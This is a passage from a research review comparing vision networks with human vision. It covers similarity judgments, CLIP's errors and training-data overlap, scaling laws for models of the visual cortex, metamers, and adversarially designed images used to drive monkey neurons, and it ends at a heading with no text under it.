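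Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, explain why classifying images well doesn't determine how a network judges similarity. To label ImageNet, a network has to separate tabby cats from every other class, but the loss doesn't reward it for placing them nearer to other cats than to raccoons. The same is true of training a network to match images with captions. Once a group of images is far enough from everything else, its exact position hardly affects the loss. Any large-scale order in the network's representations must therefore come from visual resemblance between related classes and from side effects of how the network learns.

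### What more varied data adds

Larger datasets helped when the rest of the training stayed similar. Three vision transformers trained on ImageNet scored between 37.0% and 38.3%, and versions trained on the larger 14-million-image ImageNet scored four to seven points higher. The larger-data versions still scored well below a standard ResNet-50 trained on a tenth of the data, which suggests the other training settings mattered more than the extra images.

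Without the probe, the web-scale model ViT-G/14 has the highest score in the study, at 53.9%, but this is only about one point above the cosine-softmax ResNet-50, and ALIGN scores well below an ordinary classifier. With the probe, all five web-scale models score higher than every network trained on ImageNet. The paper's discussion puts their scores at 60% to 61.5%, a few points higher than its own table does, so only the size of their lead is uncertain. These models contain more of the information people use to judge similarity, but they do not weight it as people do.

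The advantage also varies by subject. Muttenthaler and colleagues sorted the triplets with VICE, a statistical model fitted to the human answers. It describes each object by 45 interpretable qualities, such as being an animal or being related to sport. Networks trained on ImageNet did worst on an animal-related quality and image-text models did well, but image-text models were among the worst on vehicles without the probe. With the probe, the two groups differed most clearly on sport, perhaps because a racket and a ball look nothing alike and a network has to learn their connection from scenes or captions that include both.

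The evidence for scale is stronger on triplets where VICE predicts that nearly everyone would agree. On these, the image-text models and ViT-G/14 made almost no errors even without the probe, while ImageNet networks still made many. Much of the remaining gap between web-scale models and people must therefore come from triplets that people find less clear-cut. VICE, which is fitted to human answers and uses no images, reaches 64% accuracy, so a good part of that gap is still predictable.

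More images of the same sort may not close the gap between models' similarity judgments and people's. CLIP learned from 400 million images and BASIC-L from 6.6 billion, yet their scores with the probe are almost the same. Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that larger datasets are unlikely to be enough and that networks may need additional kinds of supervision. EcoSet was designed to produce more human-like vision than ImageNet, but networks trained on it matched people's similarity judgments less well than those trained on ImageNet.

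These findings also hold outside the triplet task. In two earlier studies, 20 people each arranged photographs on a screen so that similar ones lay close together, using 118 images in one study and 144 in the other. Muttenthaler and colleagues computed the rank correlation between people's similarities for all pairs of images and each network's. Training data and objective again mattered, while accuracy, architecture and size did not. The probe fitted to THINGS also improved the match on both sets of arrangements, which suggests that it captures something general about how people compare objects.

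### Diffusion models and newer systems

Stable Diffusion did well on recognition errors and very well on shape bias, but less well at grouping objects as people do. Linhardt, Morik and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models*, tested three versions trained on LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion captioned web images. They fed each photograph to the model with a little noise added and recorded the activity of every block of the network. The best block scored only 43.3% to 45.5%, depending on the version, about the same as self-supervised networks trained on ImageNet alone. A probe raised the scores to slightly above those of ImageNet networks but left them short of the image-text models.

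When the researchers also gave the model a prompt naming the object in the photograph, its score held up under heavy noise. This is weak evidence about its vision, because an object's name already provides a good deal of information about what it belongs with. The low scores without a prompt may mean that the information is missing or is in a form that neither cosine similarity nor a linear probe can extract. In either case, a model can have a human-like preference for shape and make human-like errors without arranging objects as people do.

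Athreya and Malladi brought the comparison up to 2026 with their 45 models. Among the 15 image encoders, CLIP was still the best on THINGS, while DINOv2, a large self-supervised model trained without captions, ranked near the middle. On a separate test of picking the odd one out from three coloured marks, DINOv2 ranked first among the encoders and CLIP was unremarkable. Two good encoders can therefore capture different kinds of similarity, which an overall ranking would hide.

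The same study included 23 closed commercial models, which answer in words. Ten of them beat the best encoder on THINGS, and so did GPT-5-Nano, the smallest of the group by its maker's tiers, so size alone does not explain the result. The confidence intervals of individual models overlap, and Athreya and Malladi base their claim on the group as a whole. None of the seven open vision-language models did better than a model that always picked the same position. Several such models contain an encoder that groups objects well when tested directly, so the failure probably occurs between the encoder and the answer in words. The tests also differ, because an encoder processes the three images separately, while a conversational model sees all three in one numbered picture and can compare them.

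### When similarity depends on the question

People's sense of what is alike shifts with context, so fixed representations may be the wrong thing to compare with them. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, used data from an experiment in which people saw a central photograph surrounded by eight others and chose the two most like it. The researchers turned these choices into triplets, with the central photograph as context. In a triplet of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart, people left out the canoe when the central photograph was of a deer, whereas a model that did not use the deer as context paired the two vehicles.

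Their remedy lets the context photograph $c$ decide which features count:

$$s_{ij|c} = \tilde{x}_i^{\top} A_c\, \tilde{x}_j$$

Here $\tilde{x}_i$ and $\tilde{x}_j$ are adjusted representations of two images, and $A_c$ is a matrix that a small network computes from the context. Including the context improved odd-one-out accuracy by up to 15% over a version without it, and it helped DINOv2, the image-text model SigLIP and a supervised vision transformer. The size of the gain is limited evidence about everyday judgments, because the participants had to compare everything with the central photograph and so the context was bound to matter.

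*The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) deals with the same ambiguity by collecting people's odd-one-out votes separately for each aspect of a picture. In one of its examples, the measured similarity between video frames depends mostly on the camera angle and the sunshine, but a text prompt can make it depend on the position of a cup's handle.

THINGS leaves this choice to the participant and draws the objects in each triplet at random. As Muttenthaler and colleagues point out in the 2023 paper, people therefore decide mostly by broad category and less by finer features. A high score shows that a network arranges broad categories roughly as people do, but it is weak evidence that the network would compare two chairs as a person does.

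*Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models* (Bonnen, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tested people and vision models on sets of three images. Two images showed the same object from different angles, and the task was to find the one that showed a different object. Over 500 people gave 35,000 answers. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, people scored 78, the largest DINOv2 model scored 44, and CLIP models averaged 29. Scale helped, as a thirteenfold increase in parameters raised DINOv2's score from 32 to 44. But the task has a correct answer, so it tests ability more than how closely models resemble people. People also had unlimited time, and the paper cites earlier experiments in which people who saw such images for less than a tenth of a second did about as well as the models.

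### The missing robust networks

Few researchers seem to have tested adversarially trained networks on semantic similarity. The 2022 study's table contains none, and neither Linhardt and colleagues nor Born and colleagues tested any. Ahlert and colleagues had scores for two robust ResNet-50s but did not compare them with web-scale models. On this measure, then, training on large and varied datasets has been shown to beat ordinary ImageNet training, but nobody yet knows whether robust networks would do as well.

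Either result is plausible. Adversarial training on ImageNet uses the same thousand labels, and training a network to resist tiny changes does not train it to place a racket near a ball. But changing only the objective moved a ResNet-50's score by as much as 12 points, and adversarial training changes the objective considerably. The accuracy it loses should hardly matter, given how weakly accuracy predicts the score. The robust ResNet-50s and the human answers already exist, so a first test would need no new training or participants.

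The closest broad evidence is indirect. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, compared the robust accuracy of 118 models with their scores on 106 Brain-Score benchmarks. They found that scores on the behavioural benchmarks often fell as robust accuracy under the stronger attacks rose. But those benchmarks cover many tasks, mostly object recognition, so the result can't replace a direct test of whether models judge similarity as people do.

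### Which copy looks closer to the original?

Engineers who build programs to compress or sharpen images need a measure of how different two pictures look. Comparing pixel by pixel works poorly, because moving a photograph slightly to one side changes nearly every pixel and hardly anything a person would notice. A learned perceptual metric compares the activity that the two pictures cause inside a trained network instead:

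$$d(x_0,x_1) = \sum_{l}\frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\lVert \tilde{y}^{\,l}_{0,hw} - \tilde{y}^{\,l}_{1,hw}\right\rVert^2$$

At each position $(h,w)$ in each chosen layer $l$, the formula takes the squared difference between the network's responses $\tilde{y}$ to the two pictures, scaled to a standard length. It averages these squared differences over the layer's height $H_l$ and width $W_l$, then adds the averages from all the chosen layers.

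Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022), in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, tested such metrics on BAPPS, a set of 161,000 small image patches with human judgments. A person sees a patch and two altered copies, which may be blurred, noisy, compressed or the output of an image-processing program, and says which copy is closer to the original. The metric picks the copy with the smaller distance, and its score is the percentage of people who chose the same copy. If four out of five people chose the second copy, a metric scores 80 for picking that copy and 20 for picking the first.

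A metric can outscore a person on this scale. In the same example, two people drawn at random would agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, which *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* calls human consensus. On the whole of BAPPS, the human score is 73.9, while a metric that always sided with the majority would get about 80. A network with random weights already scores 64.3, so the useful range is narrow.

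Within that range, networks that classified images more accurately were worse at matching human similarity judgments. AlexNet scored 68.9, above all the standard modern networks in the study. ResNet-18, with 52.0% accuracy on a low-resolution version of ImageNet, scored 68.5, and EfficientNet-B5, with 66.3%, scored 67.2. Kumar and colleagues then trained 722 networks with different depths, widths and training times. The score rose with accuracy at first, peaked in networks that were 20% to 40% accurate, and then fell. Stopping a ResNet-50 after the first few passes through the data raised its score from 68.2 to 69.7. A six-layer ResNet, also stopped early, reached 70.2 when patches were compared by the network's average response over the whole patch. The best earlier network trained directly on human judgments from BAPPS had the same score.

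The cause of the low scores is still unknown. Networks with low scores were not less sensitive to distortion. Training on fewer classes narrowed the difference between a shallow and a deep ResNet but did not remove it. Networks with low scores also did not rely more on fine detail. The shallow ResNet relied on it more than the 200-layer one and still had the higher perceptual score. An adversarially trained network's preference for coarse structure therefore does not guarantee that it will judge these patches well. Its lower accuracy does not guarantee this either, because dropout, a training technique that switches off random units, reduced both accuracy and perceptual score.

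All the networks in that study were ordinary ImageNet classifiers, so it did not compare robust networks with web-scale ones. In principle, robust networks have an advantage as metrics because they are less likely to place two copies of an image far apart when a person sees no difference between them. But the copies in BAPPS differ by blur, noise and similar distortions that were not chosen to fool a network, so this advantage may not raise their scores. Researchers have also used adversarially trained versions of CLIP as perceptual metrics, but these combine adversarial training with web-scale data and cannot show which contributes more.

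## Is it model size, data or language supervision that helps?

CLIP differs from a standard ResNet-50 in at least three ways. Its image encoder is a vision transformer, it learned from about 300 times as many images, and it did so by matching those images with captions. Any of these could explain why its errors are more like people's. Most of the evidence suggests that the training data matters most, and that what the images show matters more than how many there are. Larger models are not reliably more human-like, and captions seem to add little when the images stay the same. On some measures, scale has stopped helping. The most accurate networks rely on different parts of an image than people do, and they predict activity in the visual cortex no better than older networks do.

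### Three explanations for CLIP's errors

In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues tested three explanations for CLIP's high kappa with people, one of which was the amount of data. Noisy Student learned from almost as many images as CLIP but has a much lower kappa, so a very large training set is not enough. The comparison is flawed, though, because another model predicted Noisy Student's labels, while CLIP learned from text on the web. A model that learns from another model's predictions may also learn that model's mistakes.

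Another possibility was that CLIP had better labels. About 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong, and CLIP did not learn from ImageNet's labels. The researchers used CLIP to relabel all 1.3 million ImageNet pictures and trained two new ResNet-50s on the new labels. One learned only CLIP's top choice for each picture, and the other learned the probability CLIP gave each class. The second network reproduced those probabilities almost exactly. Yet neither network's errors were much more human-like than a standard ResNet-50's, and neither network coped much better with distorted images. A network can evidently match CLIP on ordinary photographs without sharing its strengths on unusual ones. The experiment does not test the value of captions, because the new labels were still limited to ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

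That left the loss CLIP uses to match images with text. OpenAI also trained a version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 as its image encoder, using the same loss and the same 400 million images. It did poorly on nearly every kind of distorted image except those that keep only fine detail. A transformer trained with the same loss and data did far better, so neither the loss nor the data can be the whole explanation. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the loss and the architecture work in combination. Convolutional networks can still do well, as BiT-M and SWSL did after training on large labelled datasets.

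A cleaner way to test language supervision is to keep the images the same and change only how the model learns from them. Fang and colleagues did this in 2022, as Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) report in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. Fang's group scored models by effective robustness, which is accuracy on unfamiliar images beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy predicts:

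$$\rho = a_{\text{new}} - \beta(a_{\text{ImageNet}})$$

Here $a_{\text{new}}$ is the model's accuracy on the unfamiliar images, $a_{\text{ImageNet}}$ is its accuracy on ImageNet, and $\beta$ gives the accuracy on the unfamiliar images that ImageNet-trained networks usually reach with the same ImageNet accuracy. Models trained on the same images had similar effective robustness, whether they learned from captions, from labels, or without labels before a final stage of labelled training. Architecture also made little difference. These results are consistent with the poor results of the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, because effective robustness adjusts for a model being weak overall. But it is based only on how many unfamiliar images a model gets right, so it does not measure whether people fail on the same ones.

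### Data, architecture and size across 52 models

Geirhos and colleagues also fitted a linear regression to the kappas of all 52 models in their comparison. In outline, it has this form:

$$\kappa = b_0 + b_1 T + b_2 D + b_3 S + b_4\,(D \times S)$$

$T$ is 1 for a transformer and 0 for a convolutional network, $D$ is 1 for a training set larger than ImageNet, and $S$ is 1 for self-supervised training. The last term lets the effect of more data depend on the training objective. Large datasets had the clearest effect (p = 0.00003, where p is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect). Transformers also had a significant effect (p = 0.019), as did the combination of dataset size and objective (p = 0.006), but the objective alone did not (p = 0.10). Together these factors explain about half of the variation in kappa. In a similar regression for accuracy, large datasets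 had a strong effect and transformers alone had none.

The regression supports the view that data matters most, but it treats 14 million training images the same as 940 million. All eight self-supervised networks were trained only on ImageNet, so the estimated combined effect of data and objective probably depends on CLIP alone. The models are also not independent, since six of those trained on large datasets belong to the BiT-M family.

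The regression does not include model size, but the individual scores allow a rough check. BiT-M includes three pairs of networks with the same depth and training data but different widths, and in every pair the wider network has the lower kappa (0.228 against 0.240, 0.204 against 0.252, and 0.233 against 0.243). The self-supervised SimCLR networks come in three widths, and kappa is 0.18 for all of them, although the widest gets 68% of the distorted images right and the narrowest only 60%. Most of the differences in kappa are too small to mean much individually, but there is no sign here that larger networks make more human-like errors when the data stay the same. Size made no difference to odd-one-out accuracy either.

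### Why the same data produce the same errors

According to the shortcut hypothesis, networks trained on the same images learn the same misleading cues, so data should matter more than design. This would explain why ResNet-50's errors were closer to those of VGG-16, which was trained on the same photographs, than to those of another ResNet-50 trained on repainted ones. On photographs repainted in the style of a painting, ResNet-50's kappa was 0.56 with VGG-16 and 0.09 with the other ResNet-50.

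The hypothesis also predicts that a network too restricted to learn the usual shortcuts will make different errors. Geirhos and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with a small vision transformer, which is very flexible, and with BagNet-9, which can use only tiny patches of an image and ignores how they fit together. ResNet-50's kappa on silhouettes was 0.68 with the transformer and 0.14 with BagNet-9, and on sketches it was 0.67 and 0.31. But on images with conflicting shape and texture, the two values were almost equal, at 0.48 and 0.44, and the researchers accept that this may count against the hypothesis.

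If the hypothesis is right, a more flexible architecture will not remove shortcuts, because it can learn them too, and neither will more photographs of the same kind. Images in which the old cues stop working, such as drawings without texture or objects in unusual places, should help. However, the experiment with repainted pictures is an extreme case, because its designers chose the pictures to make texture useless. Models trained on two ordinary collections of photographs might make much more similar errors.

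### Has CLIP already seen the test?

The variety of web images creates a problem for the benchmarks. ImageNet consists almost entirely of photographs, so a sketch is out-of-distribution for a network trained on it, but sketches are common on the web. Geirhos and colleagues thought it unlikely that CLIP's training data included many of their stranger distortions, but likely that it included more greyscale and low-contrast pictures than the other models' data did. If so, CLIP may have an advantage on these tests because it was trained on similar images.

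In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) looked for such overlap in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. They found that 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of ImageNet's classes, had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% that had them in ImageNet. A CLIP model trained on LAION recognised 69% of the sketches that had a duplicate in its training data but only 35% of those with nothing similar. This overlap matters for the comparison with humans because the sketches in the model-vs-human benchmark come from ImageNet-Sketch.

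To measure how much the overlap helped, the researchers removed it and trained CLIP again. For each test sketch $t$, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every web image $x$ that was more similar still:

$$\text{delete } x \text{ if } s(t,x) > \max_{z\in\text{ImageNet}} s(t,z)$$

The similarity $s$ is the cosine similarity between two images' representations in another CLIP model. The filter removed 8.3 million of about 200 million images, leaving a training set no more similar to the sketches than ImageNet is. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet-trained network with the same accuracy on ordinary images would score about 14%, so CLIP kept roughly 31 points of its 36-point lead.

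However, this filter removes only close matches. It may delete a sketch of a dog that resembles a test sketch but leave millions of sketches of other things. A model could learn how drawings depict objects from those sketches and learn what dogs look like from photographs. In the 2024 study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore tried to remove every drawing, painting and other rendition. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand and used most of them to train programs that tell photographs from renditions. At least 7.9% of the deduplicated LAION images were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. Renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the filtered set from 2023, or more than 11 million images.

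The researchers then trained CLIP models from scratch on equally large sets of 57 million images and tested them on cleaned versions of the usual benchmarks:

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When drawings and other renditions are removed from its training data, CLIP loses more than half of its accuracy on them but does as well as before on photographs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compare its remaining accuracy on renditions to that of ImageNet-trained networks. The relative loss was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so adding photographs does not make up for the missing renditions. However, models that had seen more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach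 a given accuracy on renditions. CLIP also kept its effective robustness on unusual photographs after the renditions were removed.

Neither study measured whether the filtered models still made human-like errors. The photographs-only model's kappa would probably fall on sketches, since accuracy predicts kappa almost perfectly on that part of the human benchmark. Robust ResNet-50s were trained on hardly any drawings, so a photographs-only CLIP would be a fairer comparison for them than OpenAI's released CLIP.

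This objection matters if the question is whether CLIP can recognise a kind of image it has never seen, because the filtered results show that much of its apparent ability came from seeing similar images in training. It matters less if the question is whether CLIP's vision is human-like. People have seen plenty of drawings too, so a model that learns to read drawings by looking at them is not less human-like for that reason, and its training may even have been more human-like.

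### Which parts of an image matter?

Other studies compare what people and networks rely on when they recognise an object. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, used maps from an online game called ClickMe. A player highlights the parts of a photograph that identify the object, and a neural network tries to name it from those parts alone. Combining many players' choices gives a map of how important each part is to people. A network's map is the gradient of its decision with respect to the pixels. The network's score is the rank correlation between its map and the human map, divided by the correlation between maps from two halves of the players (0.66).

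Of 84 networks, DenseNet121, a convolutional network, matched people best, at 38%. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, the match with people fell as accuracy rose. ConvNext, the most accurate at 85.8% on ImageNet, had a match of only 22%, the same as a much simpler network with 63% accuracy. People mostly chose parts of the object, such as an animal's face or the blade of a shovel, while networks used more of the background. Half of the networks matched people no better than a fixed map made by averaging all the human maps, which mostly marks the centre of the picture.

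Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, repeated the comparison with a larger set of models. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 explained the most variance in the human maps, about half, and among networks more accurate than it, scores fell as accuracy rose. The set included networks that first learned from web images and captions, so the decline is not limited to networks trained only on ImageNet. But all of these networks finished their training on ImageNet, where backgrounds and even watermarks help predict the label.

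Using gradients may favour adversarially trained networks, which could score higher partly because their gradients are less noisy and their maps easier to read. Fel and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment. They hid most of each photograph, revealed between 1% and 100% of the parts that people find important, and asked 199 people to decide within about half a second whether it showed an animal. Networks classified the same pictures. The more accurate networks were again less like people, this time in how their performance improved as more of the object became visible. So noisy gradients alone do not seem to explain the drift away from human strategies.

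### What happens in the visual cortex?

The inferotemporal cortex is a late stage of the visual system, where many neurons respond to whole objects. To compare a network with it, researchers record neurons in monkeys looking at pictures. They use part of the recordings to fit a linear formula that predicts each neuron's response from the network's activity. The score measures how well the formula predicts responses to new pictures.

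Linsley and colleagues report that networks got better at predicting neurons' responses as their ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%, where they explained about half of the variation in those responses. Above that accuracy, their predictions got worse. EVA-02, a 2023 model with better than human accuracy on ImageNet, predicted the responses about as well as MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019. Among the less accurate networks, those with larger training sets made better predictions, but neither the number of parameters nor the variety of the data explained the differences among the more accurate ones.

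Adversarial training did not help in a study by Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex*. They tested 135 networks, including 15 trained to resist noise or adversarial examples and 23 trained on extra data. All of them faced the same trade-off between accuracy and how well they predicted the responses of neurons in monkey inferotemporal cortex. The evidence is narrow, though, because each of the two monkeys saw only 14 photographs, shown at many positions, and the electrodes were in areas identified by their response to faces.

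These studies compare finished models that differ in many ways, which makes it hard to say what caused the decline. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, instead trained more than 600 models themselves and varied the architecture, the number of parameters and the number of images separately. They scored each model on how well it predicted neurons in four visual areas, and on how far it confused the same objects as primates do. With $\tilde{C}$ for the computation used in training, in units of $10^{13}$ operations, the scores follow these curves:

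$$S_{\text{behaviour}} = 1 - 1.4\,\tilde{C}^{-0.06}, \qquad S_{\text{brain}} = 0.48 - 0.55\,\tilde{C}^{-0.16}$$

Gokce and Schrimpf suggest that scale might be enough for human-like recognition, because their behavioural curve keeps rising towards 1, the best score the data allow. Their brain curve levels off at 0.48. But on the behavioural curve, ten times as much computation closes only 13% of the remaining gap, and closing half of it would take about 100,000 times as much. The models learned mostly from ImageNet and a similar collection, so the prediction for web-scale training is an extrapolation, and the researchers warn that the curves may not hold that far.

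More images helped more than more parameters. The best use of ten times the computation would be about five times as many training images and twice as many parameters. Variety also mattered. Training on a dataset of scenes gave lower scores than expected from a general collection of the same size, and training on handwritten digits hardly helped. Convolutional networks scored highest when data were scarce, but with enough data the architectures reached similar scores.

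Gokce and Schrimpf also gave some ResNets ten extra passes of adversarial training with a one-step attack. The networks' scores improved, but only along the curves of score against computation already fitted to the ordinary models. On these measures, adversarial training may therefore help no more than spending the same extra computation on ordinary training. The adversarial training was brief and fairly weak, so stronger forms might do more.

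The studies agree that scale has stopped making networks better models of the visual cortex, but disagree on whether it makes them worse. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026), alignment with brain recordings again levels off, data matter more than parameters, and differences between architectures shrink with scale. Ready-made models from the library that Linsley and colleagues used in 2025 follow the same curve, which supports a plateau more than a decline. The studies use different brain data, so both patterns could be real.

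Results for behaviour may differ from those for brain data or importance maps. A network might confuse a wolf with a dog, as people do, while relying on the snow behind the animal, in which case its errors would look human-like but its importance map would not.

### Errors that remain in larger models

Recent vision-language models are far larger than any network in these comparisons, but size does not improve all of their visual abilities. Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, tested 19 open models with up to 241 billion parameters on 29,386 questions about images. Larger models usually scored higher overall, but in 375 of 10,434 comparisons between models of the same family on a particular kind of question, the smaller model answered at least five more questions correctly.

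These reversals were most frequent on BLINK, a test of visual perception, where they made up 14% of the comparisons. In a jigsaw task, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL was right 84% of the time and the 32-billion-parameter version only 62%. Some of the smaller reversals are probably chance, since only 133 of the 375 are statistically significant, even before correcting for the number of comparisons. Models in a family can also differ in their training data and image encoders, so size may not be the cause. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and leaving it on might have prevented some of the errors.

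Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, studied questions that stay hard as models grow. They tested 26 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on detailed images at several resolutions, and described the error rate as:

$$L(N,R) = e_\infty + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{R^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters in the language part of the model, and $R$ is the number of pieces of visual information it receives. The other symbols are fitted constants, and $e_\infty$ is the error that would remain however large $N$ and $R$ became. For most perception tasks $e_\infty$ was close to zero, but this average includes many questions that models kept getting wrong. In 31% of the pairings of a question with a model series, accuracy averaged below 20% across all sizes and resolutions. In these pairings, going from the lowest to the highest quarter of computation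 raised the probability of the right answer by only about one percentage point. Such failures were more common on questions that required reasoning (42%) than on questions that required only perception (27%).

Since $N$ leaves out the image encoder, these results are better evidence about adding a larger language model than about scaling vision itself. Neither study tested people on its questions, so some of the persistent errors may be ones that people also make, or may come from faulty questions.

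## What do adversarially trained models share with human vision that web-scale models lack?

Adversarially trained networks resemble human vision in two ways that web-scale models so far have not. They resist small worst-case changes to an image, and when researchers use them to create or alter pictures, people often see in the pictures what the network detects. Pictures created in a similar way with CLIP look like noise. But even the most robust networks confidently classify many images that mean nothing to people.

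The evidence comes from experiments in which a program changes an image's pixels until a model responds in a chosen way, and people then say what they see in the result. These experiments can expose failures that fixed sets of test images miss, but most of them compare robust ResNet-50s with ordinary ones, and only a few include web-scale models.

### Metamers

Metamers are stimuli that differ physically but look identical to an observer, such as two mixtures of light that contain different wavelengths but appear exactly the same colour. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) created metamers for networks and tested whether people could recognise them.

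To create one, the researchers give a network a photograph, of a bear for example, and record the activity $A$ of all the units at one stage of processing. They then give it an image of random noise, which produces different activity $A'$ at the same stage. With the network's weights fixed, gradient descent changes the pixels of the noise image to reduce the relative difference:

$$\frac{\lVert A - A'\rVert}{\lVert A\rVert}$$

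After 24,000 steps, the two images produce almost the same activity at that stage. Later stages depend only on this activity, so they also respond almost identically, and the network labels the altered noise "bear". The researchers discarded any metamer that received a different label from its photograph or matched it no better than random pairs of images match each other.

A network's metamers show which differences between images it ignores. Any system that recognises bears has to ignore some, such as pose and lighting. If a network ignores only what people also ignore, its metamer of a bear should still look like a bear to people, though perhaps not the same bear. Passing this test does not make a network human-like, since a program that copied its input would also pass.

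About 20 people took part in each comparison. They saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a patch of noise, and chose which of 16 categories it belonged to. People name at least 89% of ordinary photographs correctly in this task, and guessing would get about 6% right. For five standard ImageNet networks, including AlexNet and ResNet-50, metamers from early stages closely resembled the original photographs. Recognition fell from stage to stage and was close to guessing at the last stages. Many of these late metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers showed no consistent pattern.

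Much larger training sets did not make the metamers recognisable. Feather and colleagues repeated the experiment with two versions of CLIP, two SWSL networks trained on 940 million images, and a large vision transformer. People again did little better than guess when shown metamers from the latest stages. One of the SWSL networks is a ResNet-50, so it differs from the ordinary version mainly in its training. Metamers from self-supervised networks were no easier to recognise. Those from networks trained on repainted pictures were no easier either, so a strong shape bias does not make a network's metamers recognisable.

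People recognised metamers from all five adversarially trained models tested (three ResNet-50s and two AlexNets) significantly more often than metamers from the ordinary versions. Metamers from late layers were still harder to recognise than photographs, and the 16-option task overstates how recognisable the metamers were, because people can often pick the right category for a badly distorted image.

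Training with random perturbations of the same size did not bring the same benefit. For recognition errors and shape bias, however, random noise did nearly as well as adversarial training. But the noise in those experiments came from diffusion training and was probably much stronger, so stronger random noise might also improve metamers.

### Robustness alone does not explain the metamers

Each network seems to ignore some things that no other observer ignores. When Feather and colleagues tested networks on each other's metamers, the networks mostly failed to recognise those from the late stages of a standard ResNet-50, but did better with those from robust networks. Across 219 stages of the visual networks, other networks largely recognised the same metamers as people did. Adversarial training therefore appears to remove some of a network's peculiarities. Zanca (2025) builds on this finding,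 claiming that a metamer optimised for several models at once should be easier to recognise because the models' peculiarities differ.

Across 26 visual networks, robustness correlated with how recognisable the networks' metamers were (ρ = 0.73), but mainly because the adversarially trained networks scored higher on both. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant.

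Two modified AlexNets are about equally robust, but people recognised one network's metamers much more often than the other's. The network with the more recognisable metamers filters out fine detail before each reduction in resolution. The other begins with fixed filters modelled on the brain's first visual area, and its designers added random noise to the filters' responses during training. Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, had already found that networks with noisy responses and adversarially trained networks achieve robustness by different mechanisms. Making a web-scale model robust without adversarial training might therefore not give it recognisable metamers.

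The abilities that large datasets improve also seem to be separate from metamer recognisability. Across 26 networks, several of which had large training sets, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between how recognisable a network's metamers were and its accuracy on distorted or unusual images (ρ = −0.16 on one benchmark and −0.17 on the other). Recognisability was also at most weakly related to how well a network predicts activity in the visual cortex.

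### Changing how neurons respond

If robust networks share something with biological vision, an attack designed on a robust network should also affect a brain. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* by recording from 21 sites in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a late visual area.

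No one can compute the gradient of a real neuron's response, so the researchers fitted a robust ResNet-50 to predict each site's responses and used it to design perturbations. They showed the monkey the original and perturbed pictures, used its responses to improve the model, and repeated the process over six days. Between the second day and the sixth, the effect of the smallest perturbations grew 2.7-fold.

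To compare neurons with artificial units, Guo and colleagues divided the largest change in response by the normal variation across pictures:

$$\tilde{s}(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2<\epsilon}\left|r(x)-r(x+\delta)\right|\right]$$

Here $r(x)$ is the response to picture $x$, $\delta$ is a perturbation within the budget $\epsilon$, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the responses to many unaltered pictures. The neurons were about ten times less sensitive than the units of an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than those of two adversarially trained networks. The gap between the neurons and the adversarially trained networks is probably wider than measured, because attacks designed on an imperfect stand-in for the neurons underestimate their sensitivity.

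The neurons responded to perturbations with an $\ell_2$ budget of 1, which people detected only 51% of the time (chance was 50%). A budget of roughly 2.5 to 4 was enough to make a site respond as strongly to a picture from its least preferred category as to its preferred categories. At a budget of 10, such pictures drove the sites to 310 spikes per second on average, compared with 216 for their preferred categories.

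However, these pictures usually did not look like the preferred category, so a perturbation can strongly affect a neuron without containing anything people would recognise. Neural control is therefore limited evidence of similarity to human perception, but it does show that robust networks can be used to find image changes to which neurons are unusually sensitive.

Two later studies extend this work. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) report that Gaziv and colleagues (2025) also changed responses in primate cortex with images optimised on robust networks, and that Prince and colleagues (2026) controlled neural responses more strongly with adversarially trained networks than with non-robust ones. Guo and colleagues did not make that comparison in their main experiment, which used a robust network as the stand-in throughout.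 Reznik and colleagues caution that such effects can arise even if a network matches biological vision only in part.

### Changing what people see

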